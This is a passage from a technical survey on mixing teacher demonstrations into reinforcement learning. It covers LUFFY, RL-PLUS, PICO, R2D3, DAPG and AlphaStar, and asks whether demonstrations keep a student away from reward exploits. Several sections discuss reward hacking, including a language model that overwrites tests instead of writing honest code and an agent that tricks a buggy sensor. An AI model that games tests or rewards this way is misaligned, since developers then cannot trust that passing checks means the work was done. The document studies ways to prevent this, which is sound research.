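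### LUFFY's objective

Yan and colleagues start from GRPO with seven rollouts and one demonstration, and change how the demonstration enters the objective. They set the teacher's probability to 1 for every token, so they don't have to compute it, the teacher and student can use different tokenisers, and existing datasets can be used. The importance ratio is then the student's probability of the teacher's token, which never exceeds 1.

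LUFFY also removes clipping from the demonstration, because clipping would be unbalanced with a denominator of 1. It would never take effect for a positive advantage, but it would erase the gradient of every token with a probability below 0.8 for a negative one. (Every demonstration in the experiments earns the maximum reward, so none has a negative advantage.) The full version of LUFFY removes clipping from the student's rollouts too, because they hit the limits more often than in purely on-policy training.

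The last change is a *shaping function*, f(x) = x/(x + γ) with γ = 0.1, which replaces the plain ratio. If d is the demonstration, A_d its advantage and Z a normalising constant, training maximises

$$J_{\text{LUFFY}}=\frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_t f\big(\pi(d_t\mid x,d_{<t})\big)A_d+\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_t w_{i,t}A_i\right]$$

where the second sum covers the rollouts, here without clipping.

The effect of the shaping function shows up in the gradient on the logit of the teacher's token. If the student gives that token probability p, the gradient is

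$$f'(p)\,p(1-p)\,A_d,\qquad f'(p)=\frac{\gamma}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

Without shaping, f′ is 1 and the gradient is p(1 − p) times the advantage. The SFT gradient is 1 − p. The table gives the gradient's size for an advantage of 1.

| Student's probability of the teacher's token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped weight | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| LUFFY's shaping | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.069 |
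| SFT | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With the unshaped weight, a token to which the student assigns a probability of about one half gets 25 times the push of an unlikely token. This makes it much harder to change the student's strategy. An honest program and one that overwrites the tests may share their imports, function signatures and much of their phrasing, and differ at only a few tokens. If the student usually overwrites the tests, the honest choice at those tokens is unlikely and so gets the weaker push.

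Suppose a demonstration has 1,000 tokens. The student gives 990 of them a probability of 0.5 and the other ten, which are decisive, a probability of 0.01. The decisive tokens receive 0.04% of the total push under the unshaped weight, 1.2% under LUFFY's shaping and 2% under SFT, so shaping restores most of the relative emphasis that SFT gives them. In absolute terms, the push on them is still much weaker than under SFT. With two candidate tokens, a constant advantage and equal step sizes, raising the probability of the teacher's token from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as many updates under the unshaped weight as under SFT, and almost six times as many with shaping.

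The constant γ sets which tokens get the strongest push, with the peak at a probability of γ/(1 + 2γ). Yan and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.5 and got the best scores with 0.1, which puts the peak at about 8%. The shaping function raises the gradient by at most a factor of 1/γ, which is ten in LUFFY. At a probability of 0.0001, the push is still only a thousandth of what SFT would give, so LUFFY may do little for a strategy that depends on such an unlikely token.

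The unshaped weight also affects *entropy*, a measure of how widely the student spreads its probability across tokens. Yan and colleagues found that entropy fell much faster with unshaped demonstrations than in on-policy RL, as the student reinforced the teacher's tokens that it already favoured. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) observed the same rapid fall when they weighted an imitation loss by the student's token probability. When they removed the weight, entropy rose sharply, which they attribute to the demonstrations disrupting the model's established habits. A student that has lost most of its entropy rarely samples alternatives, so its own rollouts are unlikely to correct a bad choice of strategy later.

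### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues' theorem that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, rests on this bound for K updates:

$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,L\,w_{\max}}{K\,w_{\min}}}$$

where J₀ and J* are the initial and optimal values of the objective, L limits how quickly its gradient can change, σ limits the gradient from any one sample, and every weight lies between w_min and w_max. They write that setting the teacher's probability to 1 preserves the guarantee.

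The proof does not support that claim. To show that the weighted gradient points, on average, in the direction of the true gradient, it moves the weight outside the average as if the weight did not depend on the sample, but importance weights do. Suppose two samples push a parameter by +1 and −1. The mean gradient is zero, so the parameter is at a stationary point, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the mean update is +0.4 and training moves the parameter away from that point.

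With exact weights one could repair the argument, because the weights would then correct for the sampling. A denominator of 1 rules this out. It would be the true probability only for a teacher that always wrote this one solution, and such a teacher covers almost nothing of what the student might write. The update follows a different objective. For a fixed advantage, the unshaped demonstration term is the gradient of

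$$A_d\sum_t \pi(d_t\mid x,d_{<t})$$

which is the total probability that the student gives to the teacher's next tokens, scaled by the advantage. Training can settle where the pull of this term balances the pull of the rollouts, and expected reward need not be stationary there.

The bound also weakens as w_min falls. With a denominator of 1, the smallest weight is the student's lowest probability for any teacher token. If that is 0.0001, the bound requires 10,000 times as many updates as it would with all weights equal to 1. An informal argument that shaping reduces the variance of the weights has a similar gap, because it assumes that the weights average 1, but student probabilities average less than 1 unless the student is certain of every token.

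We could conclude little about steering even from a sound version of the theorem, because a policy that always exploits the reward is also a stationary point. The case for LUFFY therefore depends on experiments.

### Guided policy search

The idea of feeding good examples into an importance-weighted objective comes from robotics. Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced *guided policy search* in 2013, for tasks such as walking, where nearly every random pattern of movement ends in a fall. Levine (2013), in *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control*, gives a basic form of its estimate of the expected return:

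$$J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,R(\tau_i)$$

Here τ_i is a complete sequence of states and actions, R is its total reward, and Z(θ) makes the weights sum to 1. The method starts from one successful demonstration. An optimisation algorithm builds a distribution q of similar, high-reward movements around it, so the developer knows the probability of every sample. The policy first imitates guiding samples drawn from q. Training then alternates between improving the policy's estimated return and adding new samples from the policy. In Levine's experiments with a simulated two-legged walker on sloping ground, each terrain contributed 80 guiding samples, plus ten policy samples at every iteration.

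Normalisation keeps the signal from vanishing when the weights are tiny, but it gives nearly all the influence to the samples closest to what the policy already does. Two samples with raw weights of 10⁻⁵¹ and 10⁻⁵³ receive 99% and 1% of the total. Starting with imitation helps because it makes the guiding samples probable before the weights are applied. Levine still reports trouble with poor local optima. He attributes it to the objective, in which a sample that is improbable under the policy has almost no effect, whatever its reward.

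Later versions moved away from importance weights, and Levine describes one that drops them and trains by supervised learning instead. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) explains that such methods adapt the teacher to produce data suited to the student, gradually constraining the teacher to match the learned policy. In earlier versions, guarantees on the final policy hold only once training has converged, and only if teacher and student then match exactly. Adapting the teacher is a problem for a developer who wants to preserve its strategy, because a teacher that moves towards the student may lose the behaviour that made it worth imitating.

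### Boosting or damping unfamiliar tokens

Methods for language models disagree about what to do with tokens that the student finds very unlikely. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, want to emphasise them, since they may contain what the student has yet to learn. For a teacher's token, they use the weight

$$w_t=\frac{2\,\pi(y_t)}{q(y_t)+\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where π_old is the slightly older copy of the student. Including the older copy in the denominator keeps the weight at or below about 2, however small the teacher's probability. Dong and colleagues call this multiple importance sampling. In the standard form of that technique, the mixed denominator applies to samples from every source, whereas they apply it only to teacher data, so the result still isn't an unbiased estimate of the on-policy gradient.

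q is unknown here too, so it is estimated as the average of π_old and a uniform distribution. When this estimate is applied token by token with a vocabulary of 150,000, the uniform part is negligible for any token with a probability well above 1 in 150,000. The estimate of q is then about half of π_old, and the weight is about 4/3 for nearly every token. At student probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the gradient is 1.32 and 0.67 times the advantage. The update is therefore SFT scaled by the advantage, with little importance correction left.

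RL-PLUS then multiplies the advantage by (1 − p) raised to a chosen power, which further shrinks the updates on familiar tokens, and it omits clipping. This makes it better suited than LUFFY to teaching an unfamiliar strategy. As with LUFFY, though, the demonstrations lose their influence once every rollout exploits the reward.

The ablation by Dong and colleagues is weaker evidence about the weight than it seems. RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 over six mathematics benchmarks, or 50.9 without the extra factor for unfamiliar tokens. The version listed as lacking multiple importance sampling averaged 45.5, but its results are identical to those of plain GRPO on all six benchmarks, so the comparison appears to measure the benefit of using demonstrations at all. Using π_old alone as the denominator gave 41.7, a denominator of 1 gave 44.6, and the estimate of q alone gave 47.5. On the published formulas,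 π_old alone produces a nearly constant weight of about 1, and the estimate of q alone produces one of about 2. Something besides the size of the weight, perhaps clipping, probably contributes to the differences in score.

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of unfamiliar tokens. Their method, CHORD, minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

and lowers λ as training proceeds. SFT-then-RL is the special case in which λ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. With the schedule alone, the student adopted the teacher's long-winded style wholesale. They therefore multiply the SFT loss for each token by p(1 − p), which damps tokens that the student finds either near-certain or extremely unlikely.

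The resulting gradient on the teacher's token is p(1 − p)². It peaks at p = 1/3 and is only 0.0098 at p = 0.01, about the same as LUFFY's without shaping. This may protect the student's existing skills, but it also makes it hard to train away an exploit the student strongly prefers. Like any separate imitation loss, CHORD's keeps working when every rollout exploits the reward, but its weight λ declines, so it offers little protection if λ is near zero by the time the student discovers an exploit.

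Neither approach distinguishes an unfamiliar strategy from an unfamiliar style. The student may assign the same low probability to the teacher's habitual opening phrase and to the first line of an honest program, and any weight based only on that probability will then treat them the same.

### Joint decoding

A developer can have the teacher and student write a solution together instead of correcting for the teacher's text afterwards. PICO, a method from Wang and colleagues (October 2026), does this only when all eight rollouts for a prompt fail. The teacher sees a correct solution, while the student sees only the problem and the text so far.

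At each step, PICO takes the student's 50 most likely tokens and keeps those that are also among the teacher's top k. It starts with k at 1 and raises it, up to 20, until the kept tokens hold at least 80% of the student's probability. It then samples the next token from the student's distribution, restricted to those tokens. If no value of k reaches 80%, it samples without the restriction. A solution generated this way replaces one of the failed rollouts if it passes the checker.

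The design solves the problem of unknown probabilities, although it requires a shared tokeniser. If the surviving tokens hold a share S of the student's probability, the exact weight for the chosen token is

$$w_t=S\,\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

In practice S averaged between about 0.91 and 0.94, so the weights stay close to 1. But even the lowest average divergence that Wang and colleagues report, about 0.06 natural-log units per token, gives a typical weight of around 10⁻²⁶ over a 1,000-token solution. They accept that their objective is a biased estimate of the on-policy one.

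Joint decoding, which keeps solutions close to the student's own, found a correct solution for about 80% of the mathematics questions on which every rollout of a 4-billion-parameter student had failed, and for 36% in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With PICO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 35.3% without the importance weight, 33.8% when the teacher wrote the solutions alone, and 32.7% with GRPO. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 to 33 problems, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain. The extra decoding lengthened the average training step from 28 to 44 minutes.

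The same restriction makes PICO a poor defence against an exploit that the student already prefers. Since the surviving tokens must hold 80% of the student's probability, the teacher can't exclude a token that the student gives more than 20%, and it can't raise the probability of any surviving token by more than a quarter. If the student opens with the exploit 99% of the time and with an honest solution 1%, joint decoding raises the honest opening to 1.25% at most. A rewarded exploit also keeps PICO from starting, because the rollouts no longer all fail.

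A softer mixture gives the teacher more say. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*, work on a related kind of training in which the student generates text and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, without a reward. They generate the text from a distribution proportional to

$$\pi(y_t)^{1-\eta}\,q(y_t)^{\eta}$$

where η ranges from 0 for the student alone to 1 for the teacher alone. To avoid running both models at every step, they train a third model to approximate the mixture, and they clip the importance weight between 1/C and C for a chosen constant C. If the student favours the exploit's opening by 99 to 1 and the teacher favours the honest one by the same margin, setting η to 0.5 makes the two equally likely. But an exact importance weight would cancel that increase in a reward-based update, so a developer who wanted it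 to change the student's strategy would have to leave part of the shift uncorrected.

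## Experiments with game-playing and robotic agents

Researchers combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning in video games and simulated robots well before methods like LUFFY applied the idea to language models. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019. Their agents were small and narrow by current standards, and most learned through algorithms other than GRPO. But people can watch the strategies that agents use in a game or robot simulation. They can see immediately from a video whether an agent stacked two blocks or tricked a sensor, and in one experiment they could see that the agent had not adopted its teachers' solution.

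### R2D3 and its small demo ratio

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepMind's R2D3 agent and eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In each task the agent has to reach a large apple. In Baseball, for example, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a high plinth, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and walk through to the apple. An episode can take hundreds of actions, and in seven of the eight tasks the only positive reward comes at the end. Colours, shapes and positions change between episodes, so the agent can't succeed by replaying a recording.

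Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task. R2D3 stores these in one buffer and its own experience in another. It fills each training batch with 32 short sequences, drawing each one from the demonstration buffer with a fixed probability, the demo ratio. R2D3 uses no imitation loss. Like Hy-Q, it estimates the future reward of each action, and it learns from both buffers in the same way. Its network also has a memory, because the agent sees only what is in front of it.

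R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average demonstrator on four. The three comparison agents learned none. One only imitated the demonstrations, and another used them but had no memory. The third, R2D2, was R2D3 without demonstrations, and it never earned a positive reward on any task, although each run lasted at least 10 billion steps. R2D3 failed on the two tasks that require the most memory. In one of these, Throw Across, the demonstrators succeeded only 54% of the time. After Gulcehre and colleagues added 30 more demonstrations, R2D3 solved it in every run.

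To study the demo ratio, Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents, with five runs for each of four ratios on each of the six tasks that R2D3 could learn. An agent counted as successful if it collected the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Smaller ratios did better overall. A ratio of 1/256 was best on four tasks, and the ratio made little difference on the other two. At 1/256, a demonstration sequence appears on average once in every eight batches, which is far below the share of demonstrations that Hy-Q's guarantee assumes. They suspect that larger ratios made the agents overfit to the demonstrations.

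Even a small share of demonstrations changed what the agents did long before they could finish a task. After half a billion steps of Baseball, none of the five R2D3 agents earned any reward in 200 test episodes, but they had learned to pick up the bat and raise it. The R2D2 agents rarely touched the bat, and touched it even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three of the R2D3 agents earned reward in almost every episode, while the other two were stuck at the step of hitting the ball.

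In another task, Push Blocks, the agent has to push a block of the right colour into a recess. After 5 billion steps R2D2 was still wandering at random, while R2D3 spent more time in the useful parts of the room and moved the blocks much more often. At 12 billion steps R2D3 could sometimes push a block into the recess but had not yet learned to match the colours, so it had picked up the demonstrators' visible actions before the rule behind them. Its reward-driven learning sped up only after about 20 billion steps. The demonstrations could probably guide it before then because they end with an apple, so the agent can learn that the demonstrated path leads to reward while its own attempts still earn nothing.

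### An exploit that no demonstrator used

In Wall Sensor Stack, the agent starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. A door to the next room stays open only while a block touches the sensor. The intended solution is to stack the blocks so that one rests against the sensor while the agent walks through to the apple. All the demonstrators did this. R2D3 instead found a bug in the environment. If it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active after the block lost contact. R2D3 therefore didn't need to stack the blocks, and it outscored the demonstrators.

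Honest demonstrations were therefore not enough to keep this agent away from an exploit, and they may have helped it find one. R2D2, which had no demonstrations, never earned a reward on the task. To trigger the bug, an agent has to pick up a block and hold it against the sensor, and the demonstrations teach much of that behaviour. In the three-option model, honest work and exploits are separate options, but here they share most of their steps, so a demonstration of one can bring the agent close to the other.

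Gulcehre and colleagues then fixed the bug and confirmed that R2D3 could learn to stack. The agent had therefore learned the exploit either because it found it first or because the exploit earned more reward. The exploit may have earned more for two reasons, though nobody tested either. Stacking sometimes failed even for the human demonstrators, who averaged 8.6 points when success seems to have earned 10. R2D3 also discounts future reward by 0.3% per step, which favours a quicker route.

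R2D3's training objective does not favour stacking for its own sake. The demonstrations remain in the buffer until the end of training, but a value-learning agent can learn from them only that stacking also earns reward. The agent then picks whichever action it expects to earn the most. Keeping demonstrations in the training data throughout therefore does not by itself anchor the policy to them.

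The evidence is thin. Only one of the five runs on the original task learned to reach the apple, so the result may reflect one lucky discovery. The comparison of demo ratios also can't show whether more demonstrations would have prevented the agent from tricking the sensor. The ratio 1/256 was the best on Wall Sensor Stack as well, but an agent that tricked the sensor and collected the apple counted as a success. An agent trained at a higher ratio might have learned to stack more often while reaching the apple less often, but checking this would require sorting the successes by strategy.

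### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

A demonstration can also guide an agent that never trains on the demonstrated actions. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used one recording of an Atari game in which the player crosses chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

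Their method starts the agent near the end of the recording, for instance right in front of a key that it can reach with one jump. From there, the agent learns from the game score alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the on-policy algorithm from which GRPO derives. Once at least 20% of its attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game, the method moves the starting point slightly earlier. This repeats until the agent plays from the beginning. At each stage the agent has to discover only a short stretch of new behaviour, since it can already play most of what follows.

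In a toy problem, an agent walks along a cliff with N positions. At each position, one of its two actions makes it fall, and it gets a reward only at the far end. Random exploration from the usual start needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward. If the starting point instead moves backwards along a demonstration, the learning time grows only as N².

The demonstrator, who used a tool that could rewind the game, scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, and the trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12. Much of the agent's play followed the recorded route even though the objective did not reward similarity. The curriculum probably explains this, because the agent first learns to succeed from situations on the demonstrator's path and then only has to learn to reach them. It was free to leave the path wherever other behavior scored at least as well, and it collected more diamonds than the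 demonstrator. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), presents this freedom as an advantage over imitation.

One of the agent's departures from the demonstration is often cited as an exploit. A little over four minutes into the video, a key the agent needs reappears, and the agent proceeds in a way the demonstrator did not. The notes to *atari-reset*, OpenAI's code for the experiment, attribute the key's return to a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on modern hardware. But in their December 2018 paper, Salimans and Chen describe it as a feature of the game they hadn't known about: the key returns after enough time has passed. The paper is the more formal account and gives a mechanism, so the episode is weak evidence that the agent exploited a fault. It is better evidence that an agent can leave its teacher's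 route when it is rewarded only for the score.

The experiment is also hard to generalise from. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent the method was. Some runs never converged, and according to the notes in *atari-reset*, the successful run had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

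Few real tasks allow a developer to restore an arbitrary moment from a recording. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) describes a variant that doesn't need this. A *guide policy*, for example one that imitates demonstrations, acts for the first part of each episode, and the student acts for the rest. As the student improves, the guide acts for fewer steps, until the student acts alone.

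### A robot hand that moved more like a person's

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the mixed-policy training of language models because it adds demonstrations to an on-policy gradient. A simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom learns four tasks: moving a ball to a target, hammering a nail, opening a latched door and turning a pen to a given orientation. Each task had 25 demonstrations. People recorded them in virtual reality with a sensor glove, except for the pen task, where the lack of touch made this too difficult and an RL-trained agent provided the demonstrations instead.

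Their method, *demo augmented policy gradient* (DAPG), starts with imitation. The imitating policy usually failed. It could often pick up the hammer, for instance, but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations still contained information about the swing that the policy could use only once it had learned to hold the hammer properly, so DAPG keeps an imitation term during RL. At iteration k, the gradient is

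$$g=\sum_{\text{rollouts}}A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\lambda_0\lambda_1^{\,k}A_{\max}\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where s is the situation, a the action and A_max the largest advantage in the current rollouts, which keeps the second term in proportion to the first. With λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, the imitation weight halves about every 13 or 14 iterations. When the hand reached 90% success at moving the ball, after 52 iterations, the weight had fallen to 7% of its initial value. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose this decay because the demonstrator's actions are better than the student's at first but become a source of bias once the student has caught up.

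The next table gives the simulated robot time that each method needed to reach 90% success. A *sparse* reward depends only on completing the task, while a *shaped* reward also depends on intermediate progress that the designer considers useful.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | RL alone, shaped reward | RL alone, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 hours | 98 hours | never learned |
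| Hammering | 6.1 hours | 50 hours | never learned |
| Opening a door | 4.7 hours | 16 hours | never learned |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours | 322 hours |

Demonstrations also changed how the policies moved. Without them, the hand held its fingers in odd positions while picking up the ball, gripped the hammer strangely and unlatched the door with an unnatural wrist motion. With them, its movements looked smoother and more human. To test robustness, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies on a single ball and then changed its size and mass. The DAPG policy handled these changes much better than the policy from RL alone. When training included balls of many sizes and masses, DAPG still learned the task and became more robust, while RL alone failed to learn it in a comparable time.

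These results suggest that demonstrations changed how the hand solved its tasks as well as how fast it learned, but they don't establish this, because the two kinds of policy also had different rewards. The strange grips may come from the shaped rewards, which reward the hand for whatever the designer thought would help. A fair comparison would use the same sparse reward with and without human demonstrations, but RL alone learned only the pen task with that reward, and that task had no human demonstrations. The judgement about natural movement also rests on watching videos, since Rajeswaran and colleagues found it hard to measure.

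The robustness also had limits. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a follow-up, returned to the ball task with the original glove demonstrations. A policy trained with starting positions in a region 0.3 metres wide succeeded more than 95% of the time there, but only 69% of the time across a workspace 0.5 metres wide.

### AlphaStar and human play

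In AlphaStar, the largest of the early experiments, demonstrations influenced the agents throughout training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing everything their opponent does. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

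Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the need for human data with a hypothetical agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so RL will make it less likely to build them again. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of coordinated decisions needed to use aircraft well. RL may therefore steer the student away from a good strategy because the student is not yet skilled enough to benefit from it.

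AlphaStar first learns to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, then from 16,000 games won by very strong players. RL starts from the resulting policy, and a KL penalty discourages the agent from moving far from it throughout RL.

The agent also receives a summary, called z, of a human player's strategy. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, along with everything the player built during the game. During RL, the main agents receive summaries sampled at random from human games and sometimes receive a *pseudo-reward* for following them, based on how closely their own build order and units match. The pseudo-reward steers the agents more directly than a demonstration in a training batch because it rewards the chosen strategy itself. Vinyals and colleagues used the same mechanism to train 17 test opponents with hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack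 with flying units.

A smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three factions, measured how much the human data contributed. The ratings below are Elo ratings, where a higher number means a stronger player and zero is the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
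| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which had a rating of 418. Starting RL from the imitating policy added only 84 points to imitation alone, and the lasting penalty added another 380. RL that started from the imitating policy but lacked the penalty achieved a little under two thirds of the total gain over the agent without human data.

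The ratings measure the agents' strength, though, not the strategies they acquired. The tests also favour agents trained on human data, because the opponents came either from AlphaStar's own training league, whose members all began by imitating people, or from the agents trained to follow chosen human strategies. An agent with a very different style would face opponents unlike any it had trained against. The reward was also for winning, the actual goal, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty would still work with a faulty reward.

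AlphaStar's interface let it do some things that people can't easily do, such as select any set of units anywhere on the map and choose targets outside the camera's view with unusual precision. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human data. If they are right, imitating people discouraged behaviour that the reward alone would have permitted. But the evidence is the impression of one professional player, who was on the team, and there was no comparison with an agent trained without the human data.

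### Guidance that fades and anchors that last

DAPG reduces the influence of demonstrations over time, while AlphaStar maintains it. The two systems differ in almost everything else, so we can't tell from their results which approach is better. Newer robotics experiments compare the approaches more directly, but their findings contradict each other.

Dong and colleagues use demonstrations to shape a robot's exploratory movements, and they favour phasing out this guidance. On three tasks with a simulated hand, they reduce the guided exploration exponentially. On four tasks with a robot arm, they switch it off once half of the last ten training episodes succeed. Their method matched or beat an agent with a permanent imitation loss on all seven tasks. In the door-opening task, the agent with the permanent loss kept alternating between improvement and complete failure. Their policy also moved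 further from an imitating policy than the one trained with the imitation loss did, which they interpret as freedom to improve on the teacher.

In May 2026, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues argued in *XQCfD* for anchoring the agent to demonstrations throughout RL. Their agent starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, and a KL penalty of constant strength keeps it close to that policy. They tested it on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, six of which also appear in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. When they replaced the penalty with an ordinary bonus for randomness, the agent completely lost its initial skill on six of the 11 tasks and never recovered it. The penalty was unnecessary on the other five, where the imitating policy had been weak to begin with, so the agent had less skill to lose.

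A weak anchoring penalty let performance drop further when RL began but left more room for later improvement. A strong one preserved the initial skill but held the agent back when the teacher's example was poor. Palenicek and colleagues also addressed the risk that a reference policy becomes confident in situations the demonstrations don't cover. They built the policy network so that its actions become nearly random in those situations. The penalty then encourages exploration there, where it might otherwise have pulled the agent towards arbitrary movements.

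Several differences prevent a clean verdict between the two studies:

- Dong and colleagues stop the guided exploration but keep the demonstrations in the data from which the agent learns, so only part of the teacher's influence fades.
- The agents of Palenicek and colleagues that lost their skill didn't merely lack an anchor. The bonus that replaced it pushed them towards random actions.
- The permanent imitation loss in one study and the KL penalty in the other are different constraints, and the balance between either of them and the reward depends on its weight.
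- Palenicek and colleagues draw half of every batch from demonstrations, compared with 1/256 in the best R2D3 agents, and ran each experiment ten times, where Dong and colleagues ran theirs three times.

Robot agents also need an anchor partly because many of them contain a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's choice of actions. A new critic makes poor predictions, and a policy that follows them can lose what it learned from the demonstrations. In a maze task described by Uchendu and Xiao, performance collapsed as soon as RL began and never recovered. To avoid this, Palenicek and colleagues first train the critic on the demonstrations. GRPO has no critic, so a student that loses a demonstrated strategy under GRPO must lose it for another reason.

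More important for steering, all of these comparisons assume the reward is sound. They count departure from the teacher as progress if the success rate goes up, and R2D3's sensor trick would also count as progress by that standard. An anchor that "limits improvement" in such a test might be what keeps an agent from an exploit with a higher reward, as the calculation for an imitation loss of fixed weight suggests. A direct test would train the same agent on a task like the original Wall Sensor Stack, with fading guidance in one group of runs and a lasting anchor in the other, and count how often each group stacks the blocks.

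### Demonstrations in current robotics

Many robotics researchers now start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pre-trained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model has usually learned by imitation, and researchers then use RL to try to make it more reliable.

The closest parallel to mixed-policy training of a language model is *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), which combines PPO with an imitation loss on a buffer that initially holds ten demonstrations. The combined method succeeded in 93% of attempts on average, compared with 70% for fine-tuning on the same ten demonstrations and 89% for fine-tuning on 100. PPO without the imitation loss was unstable and collapsed on about half of the tasks. The combined method also finished tasks in fewer steps than the imitating policy. The paper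 suggests that RL may have found better strategies, but the policy could equally be using the same strategy with less hesitation. Better execution also partly explains why R2D3 beat the demonstrators in Baseball, who had trouble rotating the bat with a keyboard and mouse.

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses a pre-trained vision-language-action model as the teacher of a separate PPO student. The teacher gives occasional guidance, which is switched off as the student's rewards improve. With simple, sparse rewards, PPO alone often learned nothing useful. The guided student did better than PPO alone on every task, including one that the teacher had never trained on, and often kept improving after the guidance ended. These results came from a loss that encourages the student's actions to agree in direction with the teacher's. A conventional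 imitation loss gave small or inconsistent gains.

Researchers rely more heavily on human data when training physical robots, because each attempt takes time and can break something. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a large vision-language-action model on a mixture of demonstrations, corrections that people make while the robot is working, and the robot's own attempts. It labels actions by how much better or worse they were than expected, rather than using PPO, so the model can learn from old and new data from any source.

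*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar human help during training. If the robot went too long without a success, its policy deteriorated quickly and rarely recovered. The researchers therefore trained it periodically on human demonstrations, placed it in situations where it often failed, and recorded new demonstrations when it still found no solution. The benefit depended strongly on the habits of the operators who collected the data.

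## Benchmark comparisons in language models

Language-model researchers have mostly tested demonstrations in mathematics. They typically train the same student in several ways and compare average benchmark scores. In 2025, several such experiments appeared to show that mixed-policy training beats SFT-then-RL, but much of that lead came from software bugs that had weakened the SFT models.

### LUFFY's results

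Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on about 45,000 problems, each with a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. On-policy RL used eight rollouts per problem. LUFFY replaced one of the eight with DeepSeek-R1's solution, and both methods ran for 500 steps. The tests were six mathematics benchmarks, plus three sets of science and general-knowledge questions to check performance on material unlike the training problems. The table gives average scores in per cent.

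| Training method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| On-policy RL | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| On-policy RL with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT-then-RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY had the best average on both sets and used 59% as much computing time as SFT-then-RL. It also seemed to avoid a side effect of imitation, since outside mathematics the three methods with an SFT loss scored 10 to 13 points lower than LUFFY.

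The demonstrations helped only after Yan and colleagues changed how the objective weights them. Plain mixing, without the shaping function, averaged 44.4, slightly worse than on-policy RL. The shaping function raised this to 47.8, and removing clipping from the rollouts raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped on-policy RL without demonstrations. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which adapts models to specialist fields such as medicine, also reports that plain mixing fails. It attributes this partly to the weak gradient from most of the informative tokens in the teacher's text, which fits the calculation for unshaped weights.

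RL with an added SFT loss did worst of all the trained models in mathematics, and its outputs quickly grew longer than even the teacher's solutions. This is a problem for steering, because a lasting imitation loss should be the design that works best once a student has found an exploit. A different weight on the loss might have done better, but the result suggests that lasting imitation can reduce a model's skill.

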